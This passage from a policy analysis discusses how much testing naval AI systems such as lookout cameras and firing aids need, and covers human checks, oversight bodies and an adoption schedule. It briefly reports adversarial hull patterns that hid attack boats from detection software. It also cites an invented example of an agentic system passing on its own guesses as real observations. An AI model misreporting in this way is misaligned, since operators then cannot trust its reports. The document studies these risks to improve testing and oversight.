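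Rare weather is harder to test. If 1 per cent of contacts occur in fog, a trial with 30,000 contacts includes only 300 in fog. Even if the system makes no mistakes on those 300, the upper limit on its error rate in fog is 1 in 100. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) reports that fog, rain, darkness and reflections all cause missed vessels and false alarms. Combinations such as heavy rain at night in a crowded strait are rarer still.

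An average score can hide failures in particular conditions. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector for a single marina that scored about 95 per cent on a standard measure but sometimes missed vessels in strong sun glare and larger vessels of a kind absent from its training images. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between environments for underwater cameras and recommend reporting results for each environment separately.

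Heat-sensing cameras help at night, but public test data for them is scarce. The *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) ran a contest with 381 test images from German, British and Dutch waters. Even if all 381 were independent, a perfect score would not rule out an error rate as high as about one in 127 images.

### Enemies and updates

An enemy will look for the conditions in which a system fails and create them, so how often those conditions occur in peacetime is a poor guide to how often they will occur in war. Reifschneider (2026) studied attacks on the shore cameras that protect ports in *When appearance and motion disagree*. Printed patterns on an attacking boat's hull hid it from the software in up to 29 per cent of attempts. The patterns never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless in the 420 configurations tested.

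By the rule of three, that gives an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent. But the limit applies only to patterns like those in the trial, and an attacker could more simply use a real fishing boat. Houthi forces have done this, and some of their boats carried dummies to look like a crew. A camera system can correctly identify the type of boat and still miss the attack.

Software updates are another problem, because the clean contacts were collected with the old version. If the five destroyers received new software every 30 days, they would collect 15,000 contacts between updates and never reach 30,000 with any version. The Navy's new perception system for destroyers can receive updates at sea, so this could easily happen.

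*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that developers can't correct a single wrong decision in trained software, because nobody knows which part of the network caused it. Retraining may correct one mistake and introduce another. The paper also recommends that testers and developers agree beforehand on when a test is finished. Otherwise a developer could stop after a lucky run, or keep retesting until a version passes.

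Developers who check every update against the same recordings will gradually fit the software to those recordings. The Department of Defense wants its testers to keep a separate set of data withheld from developers, and wants that set to grow over time. It also wants testing to keep pace with development and continue after the software enters service.

Some software changes after testing even without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 240 testing practices. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may keep a memory. In one of the review's invented examples, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The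 version number hasn't changed since the test, so no rule requires retesting.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about such systems but may support narrow ones, such as a claim that a system works in one defined role. They suggest giving test results an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### What can reduce the number of trials?

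Good evidence from before the trials can greatly affect how much confidence a clean trial record justifies. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) sets out a theory for combining confidence from careful development with a record of clean operation. Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and that such a fault would cause a mistake in 1 contact out of 1,000. After 3,000 clean contacts, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. If the reviewers had started only 50 per cent sure, the chance would still be about 5 per cent. They should start with less confidence in trained software, because they can't find faults by reading it.

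Simulation lets engineers create thousands of foggy nights and dangerous crossings without risking a ship. They can also change one condition at a time. In *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), a simulator for groups of uncrewed boats, sharing sensor data between boats improved a detection score by about 5 points at ranges under 50 metres and by 28 points at 150 to 200 metres. Results like these help engineers decide what to test during their limited days at sea.

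A million simulated contacts mostly show how the software performs in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) compares simulated and real runs of a small boat that collects floating bottles. On the water, errors in estimating the bottles' positions could make the boat switch targets and leave its path. Each run guided by the boat's own camera also needed one manual intervention. If a simulator leaves out salt on the lens or an enemy's new disguise, running it longer won't show how the software handles them.

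**Staged release** produces evidence from real use while limiting the harm from a mistake. A navy could first run a lookout system on one destroyer without anyone relying on it, and compare its labels with radar and the lookouts' reports. At 100 contacts a day, a month without errors would put the error rate below 1 in 1,000. The navy could then let more ships use the system for advice and keep counting errors. This works only if someone notices the errors, and a boat that the cameras, radar and lookouts all miss would not be counted. A peacetime release also produces little evidence about combat.

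**Run-time limits** block certain actions whatever the AI recommends. For example, a separate program might refuse any course that passes within 500 metres of a detected vessel. Engineers can test such a rule, or even prove it mathematically, much more easily than they can test every decision the AI makes. But the rule can't protect a vessel that the cameras haven't detected. Richard and colleagues add that a mission described in ordinary language is too vague to prove anything about, so this method is better for enforcing firm boundaries than for ensuring good judgement.

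Independent backups could reduce testing the most. Suppose the cameras miss 1 vessel in 100, the radar also misses 1 in 100, and the misses are unrelated. Both will miss the same vessel only once in 10,000 contacts. Testers could check each sensor with about 300 contacts without a miss, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the pair directly. But if one in ten of the cameras' misses has a cause that also makes the radar miss, such as a small wooden boat in heavy rain, both will miss at least 1 vessel in 1,000. To rule this out, testers would have to test the two together in bad conditions, which would add back much of the testing.

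Reifschneider tested a backup that compares what a boat looks like with how it moves. If the camera system identifies a boat as a fishing boat but radar shows it approaching faster than fishing boats normally do, the backup raises an alarm. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this caught 94 to 95 per cent of disguised boats making a direct approach at 15 to 20 knots, while a simple speed limit caught 12 per cent. The two checks together wrongly flagged 12 per cent of pleasure craft, so a port with 200 of them a day would get about 25 false alarms. An attacker who knows the rules can still choose movements that avoid both checks. The simulations used positions from ships' own broadcasts, not from radar, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting results at sea.

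### Is a human check enough?

Defenders of quick adoption may reply that an AI system doesn't have to be nearly perfect if a person checks it. In two experiments, people caught most wrong advice, though under easier conditions than those on a ship's watch.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew little about AI changed their answer to match its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those who knew most. A short course might therefore make sailors trust AI more than they should, though the study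 compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

Participants also relied on advice more when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a weak test can both let a faulty system into service and make the crew less likely to question it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

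Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The adjustment only partly accounts for that gap in skill if, for instance, some civilians were not really trying.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with them, and the paper counts 516.

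In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which favoured the human check. A watchstander often sees the AI's label first. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If sailors do the same, they will check confident predictions least carefully, including the wrong ones.

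The experiments also did not test whether people notice something that the AI has missed altogether, which is a lookout's main job. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera task in which two-thirds of operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching. Experienced operators did no better than novices.

A small watch has less time for each check. Suppose a ship in a busy strait picks up 120 contacts an hour and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Two people can check them all, but one person can check only 80. Even if that person is as careful as the cadets, about 39 per cent of the AI's wrong labels will get through, mostly because nobody checked them. The table shows how many contacts the AI would need to label without error in testing to keep the final error rate below 1 in 10,000. Its error rates come from the experiments, so it is only a rough illustration.

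| Who checks the AI | Wrong labels that get through | Clean contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 30,000 |
| Two people as careful as the cadets | 8% | 2,500 |
| Two people who perform like the civilians | 18% | 5,500 |
| One person as careful as the cadets | 39% | 12,000 |
| People who miss as much as the camera operators | 67% | 20,000 |

A good human check can therefore replace more than nine-tenths of the testing, while a poor one replaces about a third. The real benefit is probably smaller, because some objects, such as a blurred shape in the rain, are hard for both the AI and the sailor to identify.

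Poor training weakens the check further, because someone who can't identify a vessel alone has little basis for overruling the AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice picture wrong followed the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

Neither experiment tested tired people. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a watch at sea lasts for hours. The sailors on USS John S. McCain's bridge were acutely fatigued before the collision. Fatigue would almost certainly make the check worse, but neither experiment measured by how much. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the time available to intervene often mattered more than the operator's experience. They also cite research in which automation improved routine work but made people slower to recover when it failed.

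*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends reducing automation bias through training, design and working procedures. A navy could measure whether this works by inserting wrong labels during exercises and counting how many the crew catches. The results would be most useful if the navy tested an ordinary crew of the planned size near the end of a night watch, without telling them when the wrong labels would appear.

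## Does the naval record argue for slower adoption of military AI?

The naval record gives good reasons to wait before removing sailors or letting a new system influence decisions to fire, but much weaker reasons to delay installing equipment while people still do the work. US rules mostly limit how many weapons the Pentagon may buy before a test and which weapons may choose their own targets, and don't make this distinction.

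### Who decides when a system is ready?

Under US law, a major weapons program can't go beyond low-rate production, the small batches a factory makes first, until it has completed an initial operational test and DOT&E has reported the results. The law limits how many units the Pentagon buys before then, but crews may already be using the early ones, as they did with the ACB-11 anti-submarine system. It also covers only major weapons programs. Smart Ship had no budget line of its own, optimal manning was a personnel policy, and the touchscreen bridge was one component of a ship, so the law probably would not have delayed any of them.

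In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 civilian posts. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests and cancellations. Each civilian post therefore covers nearly four programs, up from about two. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies.

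DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition". Its staff worry that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO reported a greater risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because the cut to DOT&E was a year old, and the full effect of optimal manning, the Navy's earlier cut to ship crews, took about six years to appear. In both cases, the cut came before the workload analysis was finished. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year from the DOT&E cut, and 13 months later the office was still analysing its workload.

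The Department of Defense has a separate rule for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, whose current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks, so Phalanx and the automatic modes of Aegis generally don't need this approval.

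The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive also lacks specific test protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

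Software that only gives advice can escape the senior review. The cameras going onto five destroyers don't fire anything, but a wrong label from them might lead a person to fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system. This would come closer to the problems on USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg, where people decided to fire because they had misidentified their targets. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work, because the Pentagon would not discuss them for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

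### What is changing in 2026?

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth signed in January 2026, set a goal of giving the forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

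Under the same order, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The destroyers' cameras can receive new software at sea, so this rule could let the Navy ask for new tests before each update. But in a GAO report published in October, officials said that some AI weapons and projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

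Congress may put some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would write the weapon reviews into law, set criteria for testing, and make DOT&E responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

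Hegseth also wants a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed up the use of drones. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), he announced it on 30 September as a remedy for a buying system that can't keep pace with technology. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will have its own component.

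The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no new legislation. The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. The published wording doesn't mention testing them. Existing testers may still do that work, but there are now fewer of them.

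An international treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to affect what navies field in 2027. Governments have debated these weapons for well over a decade, and disagreements over how to define them have held up progress, according to Just Security. Drafters would also have to decide what to do about automatic ship defences, which many navies have used for decades and are unlikely to give up.

### How long did the Navy take to correct its mistakes?

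The table gives dates for three American programs. "Recognition" means the first official document or conclusion known to acknowledge serious harm, so it comes after the first warning.

| Program | Start | First fleet use | Recognition of harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Ship controls | October 1995 | October 1996 | October 1997 | Still incomplete at the end of 1998 |
| Optimal manning | June 2001 | 2004 | 2010 | 2010 (first sailors restored) to January 2019 (new formula) |
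| Touchscreen bridges | Before 2011 | 2011 | October 2017 | 2020 (first new throttles planned) to about late 2026 (last planned) |

It took about a year to recognize the problems with Smart Ship and about six years to recognize those with optimal manning and the bridges. Fully correcting optimal manning then took roughly nine more years, and correcting the bridges was supposed to take about as long. Yorktown's engines stopped suddenly and an admiral had to explain it, whereas worn-out pumps and confusing screens could do damage for years before anyone had to explain them.

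In all three cases, somebody knew about a problem earlier. Yorktown's crew had already lost propulsion twice. The study the Navy cited for its longer workweek warned against that use of its findings. Officials knew of one flaw in the touchscreen system by 2014. So part of each delay was the time a warning took to reach someone able and willing to act on it.

The table can't show how likely a new system is to fail. These programs are well known because they went wrong, and nobody appears to have counted the ones that went well. If the Navy had introduced 100 systems since 1995, the table would look the same whether only these three or 30 of them had caused serious trouble. The delays are uncertain too. The table is too pessimistic because faults that crews noticed and corrected within a week rarely become public, but it also leaves out any harm that the Navy still hasn't recognised.

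Many other systems have probably worked well and drawn little attention. Lockheed Martin updated the machinery controls on Arleigh Burke destroyers in small steps while the Navy struggled to install Smart Ship on its cruisers, and no comparable fleet-wide trouble with those updates is publicly known. A proper count would include every major system the Navy fielded over, say, 15 years, group them by how much testing they had passed, and compare the groups' failure rates. If the untested systems did no worse than the tested ones, the case for delay would be much weaker. DOT&E's annual reports could supply part of this list, though the Navy would have to add classified results.

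Until someone does this, the dates are useful mainly for planning. If an AI system went to sea in 2026 with a serious fault and followed the timeline of the two slower programs, the Navy would recognise the harm in about 2032 and finish correcting it in about 2041. Software updates at sea should make the correction much faster, but they would help less with a badly designed console and would not make up for sailors the Navy never recruited.

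### How strong is the case for speed?

A crew may have 83 seconds or less to stop a sea-skimming missile, which is too little time to deal with several by hand. This supports automatic firing, which navies already have, but it hardly applies to engines, bridges or crew sizes. Supporters of AI could reply that better software would also save some of the time crews need to identify a target. That would be true if the software's labels were reliable. But the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg misidentified their targets, and software that made the same mistake faster would be worse than no software.

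Competition with rivals is a broader argument against slower adoption. The White House says other countries are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticised the "lagging pace" of buying new technology and the slow use of lessons from recent wars.

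Competition is a better reason to hurry with equipment used only in combat than with equipment used every day. Suppose a combat aid has an 80 per cent chance of working and saving one ship in a war, and a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden fault that causes ships to be lost instead. Fielding it untested is better than having nothing if fewer than four ships would be lost to the fault, because an 80 per cent chance of saving one ship balances a 20 per cent chance of losing four. The chance of war doesn't matter here, since both the benefit and the harm come only in a war. It does matter for a bridge system, because its faults can kill sailors in peacetime.

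The calculation leaves out the possibility that an enemy might exploit the fault. In a letter about the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could deliberately manipulate "hastily fielded systems" to cause incidents, and asked the Pentagon how it would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. The calculation also compares an untested aid with no aid at all, when the real alternative may be the same aid a few months later with some faults fixed.

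The shortage of sailors is a reason to give crews help from AI. In late 2023 the Navy had nearly 14,000 too few enlisted sailors at sea, and it can't train experienced technicians in a few months. An AI repair assistant may be better than an empty post even if it is sometimes wrong. But a short-handed crew has less time to check the assistant and fewer people who can do the work without it. The argument becomes circular if the Navy then uses the assistant to justify leaving the post empty for good.

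Supporters of speed have a stronger argument when they say that engineers learn from real use. Commander Madsen defended Smart Ship this way, and engineers in the Red Sea adjusted Aegis while ships were fighting. GAO also favours testing early, repeatedly and with users, according to *Weapon Systems Testing*, a presentation by GAO's Durbin. The argument is weaker if nobody records what the users find. The McCain crew's complaints about the bridge system did not reach the Navy's database before the collision.

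Starting early doesn't guarantee fast learning, either. In July 2026 GAO reported on nine programs that had entered the Pentagon's fast track since 2018 with several immature technologies. The programs had made limited progress in maturing those technologies, which could delay equipment the fast track was meant to speed up.

Testing also probably hasn't been the main cause of delay. According to The Maritime Executive's summary, GAO's three main explanations for the Navy's slow adoption of uncrewed systems included turnover among leaders but not excessive testing. The Navy could therefore move faster by keeping the same leaders for longer, without giving up any trials.

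### How strong is the case for delay?

Hidden faults are the most obvious reason to wait. Yorktown had passed its assessment when a zero entered as data stopped its engines, and Gettysburg had shot down a test target six months before it shot down a friendly jet. But both ships had been tested, and another six months of the same trials might have found nothing, so these cases are also evidence against simply waiting. They show a need for different tests, with conditions such as bad data, failed IFF and friendly aircraft mixed with missiles, and some of those tests would take days.

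The record on crew cuts supports delay more strongly. The Navy cut sailors across the fleet based on short trials, then spent years paying for repairs and restoring posts. Supporters of AI can answer that the mistake was cutting sailors, and that a navy can adopt software quickly without doing so. That seems right for crewed ships, and nobody appears to have proposed crew cuts because of the AI now being installed on them. The answer fails for uncrewed vessels because they are designed to operate without sailors aboard.

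People who have invested in a program also face pressure to report success. The Atlantic Fleet approved its favourable report on Yorktown 26 days after the engine failure without mentioning the failure. Today, most public claims about AI on destroyers and sonobuoys come from the companies that sell it. But waiting doesn't make people more candid, and a program that has taken ten years and billions of dollars may be harder to criticise than one that has taken ten months. The better remedy is a tester whose career doesn't depend on the result, so the cuts at DOT&E are more worrying than a short schedule.

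These arguments support different remedies: harder tests to find hidden faults, more patience in cutting crews, and independent evaluation to counter pressure to report success. A general slowdown would give navies more time before they cut crews, but it wouldn't make the tests harder or the evaluation independent.

### Does faster software development mean faster testing?

AI can now write much of a new program, and the Pentagon's procedures for using it took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). AI can also speed up the parts of testing that happen on a computer. It can search the code for missing checks, suggest failures that the designers overlooked, and write a program that enters thousands of bad values into a control system like Yorktown's in minutes.

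AI can speed up writing software and testing it on computers, but it can't make ships meet more fishing boats in fog. Suppose a new version of a lookout system takes six months to write, two months to test on computers and four months to test at sea. If AI makes the writing and computer testing ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to just under five. The sea trials still take four months, so they grow from a third of the schedule to more than four-fifths. Managers who want to go faster will then look first at shortening the sea trials.

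Faster development also produces more versions to test. If a team writes an update every month and a sea trial takes four months, four more updates will be waiting when the trial ends. The Navy could test only some of the updates, test each one less, or find a way to run more trials at once.

The last option is the most promising. Twenty destroyers could collect 30,000 contacts in 15 days, instead of the 60 that five would need. If the software only records its answers and the crew doesn't see them, putting it on more ships speeds up testing without making anyone rely on it. The contacts still have to be varied, and someone has to find out which answers were wrong.

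The Pentagon has called modern testing crucial to getting equipment to its forces faster, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The White House order also asks for plans for an AI test range, if there is money for it. A range could stage dangerous situations that ships rarely meet, such as a friendly jet with a broken IFF set returning during a missile attack.

### Could navies move quickly and still be careful?

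A navy can start by using AI only for advice. Sailors can ignore a bad answer, and their corrections show developers what to improve. This works best when a crew has time to check the advice, as with repairs. In a missile attack, the captain may have to accept or reject it within seconds, so limiting the AI to advice offers little protection. Advisory software also gets less scrutiny under Directive 3000.09, so unless that changes, a navy could introduce it quickly before it has been closely reviewed.

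Keeping full crews until the results were known would have prevented much of the trouble with optimal manning. At about $80,000 a year per sailor, delaying a cut of 50 sailors on each of 60 destroyers would cost $240 million a year in lost savings, if the savings were real. Delay also makes new equipment harder to justify, because budget officials have to pay for both the machine and the sailor. A navy could reduce this cost by trying the smaller crew on three or four ships. The trial would need to last through a full cycle of deployments and major repairs, since the 16 months on USS Milius were too short.

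Incident reports would help with every kind of system. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and the people involved usually survive to explain what happened. The published description doesn't specify whether outsiders could read the reports. A navy has good reason to hide a radar's range or a weakness that an enemy could exploit, but it could still publish yearly incident counts by type of system and give every captain the details.

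Such a repository would work only if sailors used it. Captains who expect to be prosecuted, as the McCain's captain was, may prefer not to report their own mistakes. Protecting sailors who honestly report near misses would probably improve the repository more than better software would.

These measures fit together if a navy sets a different pace for each use. For the systems now going aboard American ships, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

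| Use | When to put it aboard | When to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair assistant | Now, alongside the manuals | After a few hundred checked answers without a serious mistake |
| Lookout cameras | Now, on many ships, recording only | After about 30,000 varied contacts without a mistake, with lookouts still on watch |
| Advice on firing | Now in exercises, with the ship's weapons disabled | After an operational test with friendly aircraft and faulty IFF |
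| Equipment meant to replace sailors | Now, with the full crew | After a trial of about six years on a few ships |

The figures are rough. Optimal manning took six years to show its full effect, but a navy that measured the condition of its ships more closely might need less time. War could also justify an exception, as it did when engineers adjusted radars in the Red Sea. Under such an exception, a named officer could accept the risk in writing for a few months and tell the crew what nobody had tested.

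On this schedule, a repair assistant could be in regular use within months and lookout cameras within about a year, which most supporters of rapid adoption would accept. The timing for AI that advises on firing would depend on how soon the Navy could stage a realistic test, and DOT&E's lack of staff might delay the test more than the software would. The Navy would not remove any sailors because of AI before about 2032.
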